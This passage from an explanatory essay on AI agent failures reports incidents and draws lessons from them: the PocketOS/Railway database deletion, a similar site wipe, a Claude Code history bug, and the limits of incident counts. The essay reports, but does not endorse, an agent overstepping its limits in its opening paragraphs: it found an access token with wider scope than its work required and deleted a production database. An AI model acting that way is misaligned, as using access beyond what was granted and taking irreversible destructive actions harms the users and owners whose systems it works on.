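The agent had been trying to fix something else and treated deleting the database as a reasonable step towards the fix. On the user's computer, it found and used an access token, which works like a password for programs. The token gave access to the customer's entire Railway account, far more than the work required. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, accepted the token and deleted the database immediately.

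The API worked as Railway had designed it. It was guaranteed to carry out any command that came with a valid token. Deployment scripts had relied on this for years, which was reasonable because a person had decided in advance what each script would do. The arrangement depended on the assumption that whoever held a valid token had authority to delete the data and meant to do so. The token identified the account but did not record where the instruction came from. Provenance-tracking designs such as CaMeL keep that kind of information.

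Railway had a safeguard on its website, where customers had 48 hours to undo a database deletion, but the API, which the agent used, had no such delay. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. This remedy works regardless of which model the agent uses or what it was trying to do.

ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that the case became widely known when PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it in a post on X. Accounts of the damage differ. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage, the deletion of all backups and significant data loss. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Railway has an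 interest in blaming the agent, and its post promotes its products for agents. Its admission that the API lacked an undo period is more credible because it reflects badly on the company.

Fortune (2026) describes a similar accident in which a different assumption failed. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had wrong information about which systems were real and which were safe to delete, and it erased the live site and its database. Like the refund shop's agent, it acted on inaccurate records. Grigorev eventually restored the data with the cloud provider's help.

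### A coding agent that lost its earlier reasoning

The second incident did much less damage, but it was harder to find. In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, one of which introduced a fault in how the agent handled its history.

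Claude reasons in writing before it acts, and Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change that was supposed to clear the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, so that resuming would take less computation. Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session.

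The other parts worked as usual. The API kept as much reasoning as each request specified, and the model continued from whatever history it received. This design assumes the history still contains the reasons for earlier decisions, but that was no longer true in every session that had once passed the hour. The model kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why it had started.

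Unlike the problem with Railway's API, this was an outright coding error, but checks on the separate parts did not reveal it. The change passed human and automated code reviews, tests of individual functions, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that users had left and resumed, and a separate change to how the product displayed reasoning happened to suppress it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic investigated after users reported problems, took more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

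Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers receive. Verified networks have the same mismatch between the version checked and the version used when they run with different rounding from the one the verifier analysed. Anthropic also repeated its automated code review using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, with access to all the relevant code repositories. Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. Wider access makes sense for a fault like this one, because a reviewer who sees only the code on one side of an interface may be unable to notice that the other side expects something else.

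Another of the three changes was an instruction telling the model to keep its messages short. It passed several weeks of internal tests. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3%. A sentence in a prompt can alter the behaviour of every component that depends on the model's output, though developers tend to treat it as a minor setting.

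### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

One incident proves that a kind of failure can happen, just as one counterexample disproves a claim that a network is robust. The PocketOS deletion shows that a valid token does not guarantee an authorized decision. We can't estimate from it how often agents delete databases, because that requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which nobody has published.

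The number of failures is uncertain too. The missing production database was hard to overlook, and its owner wrote about it publicly. But a shop that pays a refund twice may never notice, and a company that does notice has little reason to announce it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures described in research papers with those reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It cautions that differences between the two may reflect which failures are visible in each source rather than how common they are.

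Collections of failed runs have a related problem, which the debate experiments make easy to calculate. In Pitre and colleagues' data, agents held on to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. If half of all debates fail, which is close to the overall rate in their experiments, the share of debates with this error that fail is

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.08) ≈ 88%.

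If only 5% of debates failed and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be 28%. Someone with only the failed debates would see the error in 60% of them either way, and could not tell whether it usually leads to failure.

A simple comparison of failed and successful runs can still mislead. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 coding-agent runs. Longer runs appeared more likely to fail, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for task difficulty. A developer who looked only at the raw figures might have limited run length, which could have made the agent fail more often.
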